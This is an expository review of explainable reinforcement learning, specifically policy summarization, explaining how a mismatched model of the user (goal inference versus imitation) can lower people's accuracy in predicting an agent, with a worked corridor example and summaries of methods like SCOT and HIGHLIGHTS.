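# Matching explanations to users: how a wrong user model can lower people's accuracy in predicting an AI system

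## How people predict an AI system from examples of its behaviour

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use or supervise them. Many of its methods explain a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. Policy summarization, also called strategy summarization, describes a system's overall behaviour by showing a person what the system does in a few situations. The person has to work out from these examples what it would do in other situations.

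Whoever picks the example situations assumes something, stated or not, about how the person will extrapolate from them. If the assumption is wrong, the person may predict the system less accurately than they would have from different examples, even though every example was true. To avoid this, researchers have proposed building the explanation around a model of the user, picking examples that work under more than one such model, adjusting the examples to each user's answers, or first making sure that user and system describe situations in the same terms. Descriptions of the problem and these remedies use a small set of terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions bring it reward.

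### States, policies and summaries

An agent is an AI system that observes a situation, called a state, and chooses an action. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) worked with an agent that treats a simulated HIV patient. Each state is a condition of the patient, which the simulator describes by six biomarkers. The agent has four actions, because it can give or withhold each of two drugs. The biomarkers are the state's features, which are the properties someone uses to describe a state and compare it with others.

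A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. Some agents choose at random with fixed probabilities (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*), but the policies discussed here give one action per state.

Showing a person the whole policy is rarely possible. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) describes a self-driving car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and readings from several kinds of sensor. Even an experienced driver will never have met or imagined many of these combinations. A summary instead shows a small set of state-action pairs, or short sequences of them, chosen to represent the rest. The summaries used by Lage and colleagues contained 12 or 24 states.

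Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, lists summaries alongside three other ways of explaining a policy: expressing it in a readable form such as a decision tree, redescribing the agent's world in terms people understand, and building visual tools for inspecting the agent. Readers of a summary see only instances of the agent's behaviour and have to infer the rule that a decision tree would give them, so their own habits of thought matter much more.

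The user, who is either a person or a program standing in for one, guesses the agent's whole policy from the summary. This guess is called the reconstruction. Its accuracy is the share of states outside the summary in which the user predicts the agent's action correctly. States in the summary are excluded because the user has already seen what the agent does in them. This measure treats all states alike, although a wrong guess about a rare or harmless state may not matter in practice. Amir and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may also score predictions on important or common states alone.

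### Prediction as a test of understanding

People's own reports are a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them, though asking would be simpler than testing their predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 participants a language model's explanations of its own answers. The participants' average confidence in predicting the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) also found no sign that users' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them.

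Someone who has only memorised the examples will fail to predict a model's behaviour on new cases. Hase and Bansal take success on such cases to indicate that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. Testing people on new cases also lets researchers compare different kinds of explanation, such as a decision tree, a highlighted sentence and a set of examples, by how well people predict the model with each one.

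*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the system's output for the input, and says what would need to change for the system to give a different one. Because participants are slow to invent edits, Hase and Bansal had the researcher make the edit and the participant predict the result, and most later studies have done the same. With the HIV agent, a participant in forward simulation would predict which drugs the agent gives to a new patient. In counterfactual simulation, the participant would predict what the agent would do for a patient already shown if one biomarker were higher. Policy summaries are usually tested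 with forward simulation.

Small design choices determine whether such a test measures anything. Some explanations reveal the output or come close to it, so a participant asked to predict the same case that was explained can just copy it. Hase and Bansal therefore kept explained cases and test cases separate. They also measured each participant's accuracy on the same examples first without explanations. They balanced the test items between the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so that participants couldn't do well by solving the task themselves and assuming the model had too. Finally, they required a prediction for every input, so that explanations that covered only a narrow set of cases gained no advantage.

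These precautions matter at least as much when the user is a program. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In one condition, the language models received only the task description and the class names. They still scored above 70% on several datasets where always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. A high score after an explanation may therefore have little to do with the explanation.

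An explanation should be judged by how much it changes prediction accuracy compared with having no explanation, and that change can be negative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used one language model to predict another's answers to reading-comprehension questions. In one case they report, the predictor had correctly predicted the other model's answer. When given that model's reasoning about a related question, it switched to predicting that the model would give no answer, which was wrong.

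### Goal inference, imitation and machine teaching

When an explanation doesn't contain the answer, users have to infer it, and they do so in different ways. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats this variation as noise in experiments and tries to remove it by telling participants to predict an output only when the explanation logically entails one. That is reasonable in a laboratory test, but outside the laboratory nobody tells users how to extrapolate. Research has focused mostly on two methods of doing so.

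Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve, then predicting whatever would achieve it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes this as planning in reverse. The observer assumes that the agent pursues its goal more or less efficiently, and asks which goal would make the observed actions efficient. The habit appears very early in life. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) recounts an experiment in which infants watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer when the circle kept to its old curved path than when it went straight, as though the needless detour surprised them. When an observer can't settle on one goal, which is often the case, the paper's model averages the predictions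 that follow from each possible goal, giving more weight to goals that fit the observed behaviour better. The strength of goal inference is that a single telling action can be enough to predict what the agent will do in states that look nothing like the one observed. However, it depends on the agent having a goal and on the user considering the right one.

Imitation means predicting that the agent will do what it did in similar states. Lage and colleagues propose it as an alternative account of how people read summaries, and stress that it involves no idea of a goal or reward. They connect it to a psychological theory that people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember. A user who imitates doesn't have to believe that the agent is rational or wants anything, which helps when the agent's purposes are unclear. But the user must judge which states are similar, and so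 depends heavily on features. Imitation also takes many observations and doesn't carry over when the environment changes unexpectedly, as Baker and colleagues point out about programs that store pairs of states and actions.

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing examples so that a learner with a known method reaches a chosen conclusion. It reverses ordinary machine learning, in which the examples are given and the conclusion is unknown. For a policy summary, the conclusion is the agent's true policy and the learner is the user. In principle, the explainer takes each possible summary of the permitted length, works out what the user would conclude from it, and keeps the one that brings the user closest to the true policy. This requires a user model, a computable account of how the user gets from examples to predictions. Amir and colleagues name this as a key difficulty. The explainer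 doesn't know whether a person watching a search-and-rescue robot will try to infer the robot's priorities or learn directly which action goes with which situation.

### A corridor with nine cells

An invented example shows how much that can matter. A corridor has nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. An agent walks to cell 6 and stays there, so its policy is to go right in cells 1 to 5, stay in cell 6, and go left in cells 7 to 9. A summary shows the agent's action in two cells, and the user has to predict the other seven.

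The imitating user copies the action from the nearest shown cell. The goal-inferring user assumes that the agent is taking the shortest path to one particular cell, keeps every goal cell consistent with the summary, and guesses among them with equal probability. Both users describe a cell by its position in the corridor, so the results don't reflect any difference in features.

Summary A shows the agent staying in cell 6 and going right in cell 1. Summary B shows it going right in cell 3 and left in cell 8. Summary C shows it going right in cell 5 and left in cell 7. Each table entry gives the user's prediction and its credit, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Where the remaining goals imply different actions in a cell, the entry is "mixed" and the credit is the chance of guessing correctly.

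| Cell | Agent's action | A: imitation | A: goal inference | B: imitation | B: goal inference | C: imitation | C: goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | shown | shown | right, 1 | right, 1 | right, 1 | right, 1 |
| 2 | right | right, 1 | right, 1 | right, 1 | right, 1 | right, 1 | right, 1 |
| 3 | right | right, 1 | right, 1 | shown | shown | right, 1 | right, 1 |
| 4 | right | stay, 0 | right, 1 | right, 1 | mixed, 0.75 | right, 1 | right, 1 |
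| 5 | right | stay, 0 | right, 1 | right, 1 | mixed, 0.5 | shown | shown |
| 6 | stay | shown | shown | left, 0 | mixed, 0.25 | right or left, 0 | stay, 1 |
| 7 | left | stay, 0 | left, 1 | left, 1 | mixed, 0.75 | shown | shown |
| 8 | left | stay, 0 | left, 1 | shown | shown | left, 1 | left, 1 |
| 9 | left | stay, 0 | left, 1 | left, 1 | left, 1 | left, 1 | left, 1 |
| Total out of 7 | | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5.25 | 6 | 7 |

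Under summary A, the goal-inferring user needs only the example from cell 6. The agent stays there, so this user infers that cell 6 is the goal and gets all seven predictions right. The imitating user copies the action from the nearest cell shown, and so predicts that the agent will also stay in cells 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. In fact it stays only in cell 6, so this user gets only cells 2 and 3 right. Someone who had seen no summary and guessed at random among right, left and stay would average 2.33 correct predictions out of 7, slightly more than the imitating user gets after seeing two true examples.

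Summary B suits the imitating user. Cell 3 represents the left side of the corridor and cell 8 the right side, and the user's only error is at cell 6, where they copy "left" from cell 8. The goal-inferring user learns that the goal is at cell 4, 5, 6 or 7, and guesses evenly among the four. At cell 5, for example, a goal at 4 would send the agent left, a goal at 5 would keep it there, and a goal at 6 or 7 would send it right, so the user is correct half the time. Across the seven cells, this user averages 5.25 correct predictions.

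Summary B helps the goal-inferring user, though less than another summary could, whereas A misleads the imitating user. With no summary, the goal-inferring user would treat all nine cells as possible goals and get only about 4.33 of the same seven cells right on average. The shortfall under B also depends on how the user handles uncertainty. A goal-inferring user who always gave the most likely action for each cell, instead of guessing evenly, would get six of the seven right. An explainer therefore has to specify both that the user infers goals and how the user answers when several goals remain possible.

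The mismatch penalty is the accuracy a user loses when the explainer optimised the summary for a different user model. If the explainer chose A for a goal-inferring user but an imitating user receives it, that user gets 2 of 7 right instead of the 6 they would have got with B, a loss of 57 percentage points. The opposite mistake, giving B to the goal-inferring user, lowers that user's accuracy by 25 points. Neither mistake is visible in the examples, because they all show the agent's behaviour correctly.

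Summary C avoids both losses. It shows the cells on either side of the goal, so cell 6 is the only possible destination, and it gives the imitating user one typical cell from each side. That user still gets cell 6 wrong, which is equally far from a cell marked "right" and a cell marked "left". But no pair of cells could make them more accurate, because if the summary leaves out cell 6, they never predict "stay" there, and if it includes cell 6, they copy "stay" across at least one whole side of the corridor.

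Summaries like C, which give both users their highest possible score, can be rare. Of the 36 ways to choose two cells out of nine, nine give the goal-inferring user a perfect 7 out of 7 and eight give the imitating user the maximum of 6, but only C does both. An explainer who optimised for goal inference alone would have no reason to pick C over A or the seven other pairs that also score 7.

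## The case for building a summary around a model of its user

The corridor example shows that a summary can work perfectly for one user and mislead another. Lage and colleagues argue that the explainer should therefore specify how the user will extrapolate, then search for the examples that work best for that user.

Other methods don't model the user. They select states in which the choice of action matters a lot, or states that differ widely from one another, and rely on users to infer what the system does elsewhere. Huang and colleagues had already built summaries around a user model, but they considered only goal inference. Lage and colleagues added imitation, which let them ask what happens when the explainer picks the wrong user model.

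### One objective for any user

Lage and colleagues treat summarization as machine teaching, with this objective:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π) over all summaries T that contain k state-action pairs

Here T is the summary, M is the user model, π is the agent's true policy and π̂(T, M) is the user's reconstruction of that policy. The function ρ measures how similar the reconstruction is to the true policy, such as the share of states in which both give the same action. The explainer fixes k in advance because people will only look at a limited number of examples.

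M contains everything the explainer assumes about how the user extrapolates, so an explainer who changes their mind about the user can replace M and search again. Since M is a program, the explainer can also test any summary on M before a person sees it, and find out which states the user would get wrong. A rule such as "show the most important states" doesn't allow this check. If M describes the user correctly and the search is exhaustive, no other summary of the same length can give that user a better reconstruction.

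Lage and colleagues justify both of their user models with research in psychology. For goal inference, they rely on the work of Baker and colleagues on inverse planning. For imitation, they draw on two lines of research. One is Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory of classification, with the example states as the remembered objects and the agent's actions as the categories. The other is the finding by Daw, Niv and Dayan that people make decisions partly by working out consequences and partly by habit, repeating what has worked for them before in the same situation. People who act partly out of habit might predict others' actions in a similar way.

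That last step is a conjecture, as Lage and colleagues acknowledge. The people in the research on habit learned by acting themselves, whereas the reader of a summary only watches. The psychology makes both user models plausible, but it doesn't show which one describes a particular person looking at a particular agent.

### Choosing examples for a user who infers goals

To turn goal inference into a program, Lage and colleagues need a formal version of a goal. IRL uses a reward function, which gives each state a number for how good it is for the agent to be there. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the state's features:

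R(s) = w · φ(s)

φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w gives each feature a weight. In a grid of coloured tiles, φ(s) records the tile's colour, and the weight for red is what the agent gains or loses by standing on a red tile. Working out the agent's goal therefore means finding w.

An agent that plans ahead cares about later states as well as the current one. The feature expectations of an action add up the features the agent can expect to meet if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

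μ(s, a) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s and the first action is a

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later states count for less. With coloured tiles, μ(s, a) is a discounted count of the tiles of each colour along the agent's path. Multiplying μ(s, a) by the weights gives the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a.

No amount of behaviour determines a single w. Doubling every weight does not change what the agent should do, and if every weight is zero, all policies are equally good. The user model therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Lage and colleagues used the rule from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, which assigns a probability to each whole sequence of decisions. The rule requires the expected feature counts to match those in the demonstrations, and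 otherwise keeps the probabilities as spread out as possible. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the behaviour.

The simulated goal-inferring user works in two stages. First it adjusts the weights until an agent with those weights would meet each feature about as often as the agent in the summary did. Then it computes the best policy for those weights and uses that policy to predict the agent's action in every other state. The second stage requires information about where each action leads, which the program in the simulations has from the start but a person would need to know already or work out.

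To pick the examples, Lage and colleagues used an algorithm called Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), which Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for teaching programs from demonstrations. It starts from the fact that each example rules out some weights. If the agent takes action a in state s, then a must be worth at least as much to it as every alternative action b:

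w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each such inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. Several examples together leave only the region where their half-spaces overlap. Examples from all states leave the smallest region, which contains every set of weights that makes the agent's policy optimal. Brown and Niekum call this region the behavioural equivalence class. A user who settles on any weights in it will plan a policy that earns as much as the agent's own, unless the weights make all states equally good. The explainer's task is to find a few examples that leave the same region as the full policy does.

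Brown and Niekum illustrate this with six cells in two rows of three. The top left cell is the exit, the cell to its right is grey, and the others are white. From the top right corner, the agent could walk straight through the grey cell to the exit, but it takes the longer way round through the bottom row. With γ = 0.9, two inequalities describe the whole region:

- The weight of white is at most 0. If it were positive, the agent would stay out of the exit and keep collecting reward.
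- The weight of grey is at most 2.539 times the weight of white. If a white cell costs the agent 1, a grey cell must cost it at least 2.539, or the detour wouldn't be worth it.

A single run from the top right corner shows both. A run from the bottom middle cell is much less informative. The agent can reach the exit from there in the same number of steps through a white cell or the grey one, so choosing white shows only that grey is no better. The two colours could still be equally bad, and a user who concluded that they were would expect the agent to go straight through the grey cell from the top right corner.

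SCOT automates this reasoning. It computes the feature expectations under the agent's policy, writes down all the inequalities, and uses linear programming to discard those that the others already imply. It then generates a run of the agent's behaviour from each starting state and records which of the remaining inequalities each run establishes. Finally, it selects runs one at a time, always adding the one that establishes the most inequalities not yet covered, until all are covered. This search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders earlier choices.

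The choice of examples makes a large difference to a learner of this kind. Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 cells, with eight features, and it needed about 17 state-action pairs on average. A program that inferred the reward from those pairs chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states, compared with 10.1% when it used about the same number of randomly chosen pairs. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks the examples that most reduce the volume of the remaining region of possible rewards, tended to stop too early. Its best version picked about eight pairs, which led the program to choose a wrong action in 18.6% of states.

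Lage and colleagues adapted SCOT to produce summaries of a fixed length. They stopped the search when the summary reached that length, and added random runs if the search covered all the inequalities sooner. In this pipeline, ρ has only two values, success if the user's inferred weights fall in the right region and failure otherwise. Brown and Niekum also prove that the greedy search comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible, but only for three versions of IRL, which don't include maximum-entropy IRL. The resulting summaries should suit the simulated goal-inferring user well, but nobody has shown that they are the best available for it.

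### Choosing examples for a user who imitates

The imitating user needs a measure of how similar any two states are, and a way to combine the examples when a state resembles several of them. Lage and colleagues used a Gaussian random field. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty developed this method in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* to label a large set of items when only a few already have labels.

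The method treats each state as a point in a network and links pairs of states, with heavier links between more similar ones. With only two actions, coded 0 and 1, it gives each possible assignment of values to states a probability proportional to

exp(−(β/2) × sum of v(s, s′)(a − a′)²)

where the sum runs over pairs of states, a and a′ are their values, and v(s, s′) is the weight of the link between them. The setting β controls how sharply the probability falls as the sum grows, and Lage and colleagues set it to 1. An assignment becomes less probable when similar states receive different values. In the most probable assignment, the value of each state outside the summary is the weighted average of its neighbours' values.

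For example, four states form a row, each linked to the next with equal weight, and the summary shows action 0 in the first state and action 1 in the last. The two middle states have values x and y, and each must be the average of its neighbours, so x = (0 + y)/2 and y = (x + 1)/2, which gives x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. The user predicts action 1 wherever the value exceeds 0.5, and therefore predicts action 0 in the second state and action 1 in the third.

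Zhu and colleagues also interpret these numbers as probabilities. If a walker starts in the second state and keeps stepping to a random neighbour until they reach a state from the summary, the chance that they end up at the state marked 1 is 1/3. A simple way to compute the values is to repeatedly replace each unknown value with the average of its neighbours' values until nothing changes. *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024) notes that this procedure is called label propagation because labels spread from neighbour to neighbour.

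For larger networks, Lage and colleagues solve all the averages at once:

π̂_U = −(L_UU)⁻¹ L_UT π_T

The subscript T marks the states in the summary and U marks all the others. L is the graph Laplacian, a table whose diagonal holds the total weight of each state's links and whose other entries hold the negatives of the individual link weights. For the four states above, the formula amounts to solving 2x − y = 0 and −x + 2y = 1, which again gives 1/3 and 2/3. When the agent has more than two actions, as in the HIV task, the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each action.

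The method's predictions depend on how similarity is measured. One setting, the length scale, determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Zhu and colleagues show that with a very short length scale, the nearest labelled example dominates each prediction, much as it did for the imitating user in the corridor, while a longer one lets more distant examples count too. They warn that it is often unclear which network is right. When they measured the similarity of handwritten digits by comparing pixels, the method labelled most of a mixed set of 1s and 2s as 1s.

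The search for a summary is more direct than SCOT. Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani designed it for active learning, in which a program chooses which items a person should label next and must estimate how much each label would help. An explainer already knows the agent's action in every state, so Lage and colleagues could replace the estimate with an exact count. The search starts with an empty summary. It tries adding each state in turn, recomputes the user's predictions and counts the errors in the remaining states. It then keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors, and repeats until the summary has k states.

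This search counts the same errors as reconstruction accuracy does. SCOT tracks only which reward weights remain possible, not prediction errors.

### What the wrong user model cost in simulations

Lage and colleagues then built summaries for each user model, gave them to both simulated users, and compared the results in three tasks:

- The gridworld is a random grid of nine by nine tiles in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points to the agent.
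- In the PAC-MAN task, the agent moves through a grid of six by seven cells towards a single food pellet with walls on three sides, while a ghost chases it.
- The HIV simulator is the treatment task with two drugs and six biomarkers.

They measured reconstruction quality by accuracy on states outside the summary and by the difference in value, meaning how much more or less reward someone would earn by following the user's reconstruction instead of the agent's policy. They used both measures because the search for imitation summaries targets accuracy, while SCOT indirectly targets value. Summaries contained 24 states in the gridworld and the HIV simulator and 12 in PAC-MAN. The results are averages over 75 random restarts.

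When each user received the summary meant for it, the imitating user was more accurate in PAC-MAN and the HIV simulator, and the goal-inferring user was more accurate in the gridworld. The gridworld agent heads for valuable tiles, and a reward based on colours captures this behaviour perfectly. An imitating user can't tell from the colours around a tile which way the valuable tiles lie. A longer summary would have helped the imitating user, whose accuracy rose with every increase in size that Lage and colleagues tried. They chose 24 states because the best settings for goal inference had stopped changing by that size.

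Within each task, users generally did best with the summary optimised for them, often by a wide margin. Lage and colleagues report two exceptions. In PAC-MAN, the goal-inferring user did about as well with the imitation summary as with its own, on both measures. In the HIV simulator, the imitating user predicted few actions correctly from a goal-inference summary made of four-step runs, yet the policy it reconstructed would have earned nearly as much reward as the agent's. Its mistakes were probably mostly in states where the choice of drugs made little difference. Whether the wrong summary did harm there depends on whether the user needs to know what the agent will do or only how well the treatment will go.

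The paper gives exact accuracies for two pairs of summaries that its authors later showed to people, one from the gridworld and one from the HIV simulator. The HIV summaries are shorter than in the main simulations, to fit on one page. Each row below is a summary and each column is a user. The paper's heatmaps of the main results put users in the rows instead, so the two layouts are easy to confuse.

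| Task | Summary optimised for | Accuracy of imitating user | Accuracy of goal-inferring user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator, 12 states | imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| HIV simulator, 12 states | goal inference | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gridworld, 24 states | imitation | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld, 24 states | goal inference | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 in the HIV simulator and 0.20 in the gridworld. The goal-inferring user in the gridworld therefore learned nothing useful from 24 correct examples of the agent's behaviour, although a different set of 24 would have let it predict the agent's action in nine states out of ten. In the HIV simulator, the imitating user reached 0.76 accuracy even with the wrong summary.

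Lage and colleagues wanted a difference that an experiment with people could detect, so they chose summaries that gave high accuracy for the intended user and low accuracy for the other. These figures therefore illustrate how large the loss can be, but give little indication of its typical size.

*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter paper by the same researchers, looks at cases where the loss is smaller. The researchers ran the same three tasks with 20 restarts, using summaries of 48 states in the gridworld and 24 in the other two. Every simulated user was again most accurate with the summary optimised for it. In the gridworld, no summary worked well for the other user. In PAC-MAN and the HIV simulator, some summaries worked much better than others built for the same wrong user model.

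Small settings affected how well a summary worked for a user it wasn't built for. In PAC-MAN, a goal-inference summary made of two-step runs worked better for the imitating user than one made of longer runs. In the HIV simulator, runs of two or three steps worked better for that user than runs of four. This is probably because 24 states make twelve runs of two steps but only six runs of four, so shorter runs show the agent in more separate situations. The goal-inferring user did better with an imitation summary built with a length scale of 10 than with one built with a length scale of 1. In at least some tasks, then, the explainer can still build the summary around a guess about the user and adjust these settings to reduce the damage if the guess is wrong.

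### How much of the result was inevitable

Most of the finding that users do best with their own summary follows from the way the simulations work. Let A(T, M) be the accuracy of a user described by M who has seen summary T, and let T_M be the summary of the permitted length that makes A(T, M) as high as possible. If the explainer wrongly assumes user model N, the user receives T_N instead. The mismatch penalty is the difference:

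penalty = A(T_M, M) − A(T_N, M)

The penalty can't be negative, because T_N was one of the candidates in the search for T_M, and T_M has the highest accuracy of those candidates for this user. The penalty is zero if T_N is equally accurate for this user and positive otherwise. This holds for any agent, task and pair of user models, even unrealistic ones, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

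The proof assumes that the explainer finds the best possible summary, which a greedy search may not do. In the corridor, a greedy search for the imitating user could start with cell 1, because each of the first five cells is equally good on its own. The best second choice is then cell 9, for an average of 5.5 correct predictions out of 7. An explainer who wrongly assumed that the user infers goals might have picked cells 5 and 7, which give the imitating user 6. The summary built for the wrong user would then work better, and the measured penalty for using the wrong user model would be negative.

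Two further gaps in the simulations could have the same effect. SCOT is designed to identify the right region of reward weights, not to maximize accuracy, so the goal-inference summary may not be the most accurate one even for a goal-inferring user. SCOT also chose among runs of a set length, while the imitation summaries were built from separate states, so the two searches considered different candidates. Even so, the algorithms nearly always gave each user its best summary, and the simulations confirm that both pipelines do roughly what their designers intended.

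They also measure the size of the penalty, which the formula does not specify. For the summaries in the table, the penalty in the HIV simulator is 13 percentage points for the imitating user and 47 for the goal-inferring user. In the gridworld, it is 39 and 71. In PAC-MAN, the goal-inferring user's penalty was almost zero. The penalty is small when many summaries that work for one user also work for the other, and large when hardly any do. How many do depends on the agent and its environment, and an explainer can only find out by testing.

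Some choices made in the simulations probably enlarged the penalty for a mismatch. Lage and colleagues tried several similarity measures and run lengths, and kept those that gave the best results when the summary matched the user. This was reasonable because they wanted to see each method at its best, but it favoured matched summaries over mismatched ones.

The two users also differed in the features they used, not only in their method. In the gridworld, the goal-inferring user had the colour of each tile, while the imitating user also had the colours of the neighbouring tiles. In PAC-MAN, the goal-inferring user had the distance to the food and the imitating user had its direction. Lage and colleagues gave the imitating user this extra information to give it some idea of what the agent could reach next. The penalty in these two tasks therefore reflects the difference in features as well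 as the difference between inferring goals and imitating. The HIV simulator is a cleaner comparison because both users started from the same six biomarkers. The goal-inferring user saw them in a coarser form, as 100 groups of similar states, but this made little difference, because predicting the most common action in each group would have been right more than 95% of the time.

Even a correct choice between goal inference and imitation leaves much of M unspecified, including whether users take into account that somebody selected the examples for them. Brown and Niekum built a second learner that does this by looking for a reward that makes the examples both optimal and well chosen. In a row of orange, white and black cells, a single run was consistent with several policies, and an ordinary IRL program rated them equally likely. The second learner inferred that the agent liked orange and black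 equally and preferred both to white, because a good teacher would have picked a different run to show other preferences. It also learned faster from SCOT's examples in a simulated ball-sorting task. People who read a summary usually know that someone put it together, but Lage and colleagues' model of a goal-inferring user does not account for this.

An explainer will rarely be sure of M, but they can use the sizes of the penalties to work out how sure they need to be. Suppose they must choose between the two HIV summaries in the table and believe that the user imitates with probability p. Choosing the imitation summary gains 13 points if the user imitates and loses 47 if not, so it is the better choice only if p is above 78%. In the gridworld, the threshold is about 65%. Below these thresholds, the summary built for goal inference gives higher accuracy on average, even when the user is more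 likely than not to imitate.

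## The case for summaries that do not depend on one exact user model

An explainer who is unsure how a user will extrapolate can choose a summary that still works if their guess is wrong. One way is to score each candidate summary under several user models and pick the one whose worst score is highest. In the corridor, this rule selects summary C. Lage and colleagues give exact accuracies for two HIV summaries, and the rule selects the one built for goal inference because its lower accuracy is 0.76, compared with 0.44 for the other. In the gridworld, neither of their summaries is a good choice, because each leaves one of the users with accuracy close to chance.

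This rule still needs a list of user models, and a real person may not match any of them. Some researchers therefore use no user model and choose examples based only on the agent. Others keep a user model but make it less strict, and also require the summary to show every kind of behaviour.

### Choosing examples by what is at stake for the agent

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, rank states by how much depends on the agent's choice. Their measure uses Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

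I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

In Pac-Man, a state with a ghost next to the player is important because one wrong turn ends the game. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of the most important states so far, replacing the least important state on the list when it finds a more important one. It shows each chosen state in a short clip with the states just before and after it. For their experiments, Amir and Amir simulated 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each.

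The most important states are often nearly identical, so the clips can repeat one another. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Less important states can then stay in the summary if they look different from the rest.

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, showed people clips of two agents at once, and asked which one they would choose to play for them. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips of a game. The opening clips misled people about the best agent, probably because it took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 participants,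 the two weakest agents were the hardest pair to tell apart, and the odds of a correct choice between them were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, as in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

These experiments show that a summary can be useful without a user model, but choosing the better of two agents is easier than predicting what either will do. The amount an agent can lose in a state may also have little to do with how much a user can learn from seeing the agent there. Suppose the corridor agent loses one point for every step it begins outside cell 6. In cells 2 to 5, 7 and 8, it loses two points by walking the wrong way, because it has to come back. It loses only one point by standing still in cell 1 or 9, which is the worst it can do there, or by leaving cell 6. Cell 6 therefore ties for last place by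 this measure, although a goal-inferring user can work out the whole policy from it. Cells 2 and 3 rank as high as the two cells in summary C, but an imitating user who saw them would expect the agent to go right everywhere, which is correct in only three of the other seven cells.

### Critical states and what they leave out

A related method looks at how decisively the agent acts. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, trained agents that choose their actions with certain probabilities and get a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent learns to act randomly where its choice makes little difference and decisively where it matters. A state is critical if the entropy of the action probabilities π(a|s) is below a threshold t:

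−Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action in a given state, and highest when all actions are equally likely. Without the bonus for randomness, an agent may settle on a single action for each state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues also tried a second definition, in which a state is critical if the best action's value exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a threshold. They found this definition more reliable, because agents could raise their entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

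Critical states can be as similar to one another as important states are, so for a highway-driving task, Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded states into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state from each. Sixty participants saw both a well-trained and a less-trained driving agent, through either critical states, random states or a one-minute recording. They then said how likely they would be to take over from each agent in various situations. Those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the less-trained agent than from the well-trained one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference.

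However, both methods rely on the agent's own estimate of what matters. According to Amir and Amir, a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. A self-driving car that hasn't learned to stop at red lights might not treat a red light as critical, so its summary would leave out the situation in which it is most dangerous. Huang and colleagues tested whether users notice such omissions in the video game Pong, with 72 participants across six conditions. Leaving out one of the two critical situations did not lower people's ratings of the agent, as the researchers had expected it would. They suggest that people assumed the agent would cope with situations they hadn't seen. They call the burden their method places on users its main drawback, and propose reducing it by working out how people generalise and showing extra states to correct them, which would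 require a user model again.

A summary of important states can also hide differences between agents. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) trained three agents to play Frogger, a game where a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored about twice as much as either of the others, but people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries still struggled to identify it. Some thought it was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs. Of the 74 participants, those who instead saw situations where two agents would act differently chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs. In a second experiment, on a simulated highway, the summary of an agent rewarded for keeping its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Participants then did badly on a question comparing it with an agent rewarded for driving in that lane.

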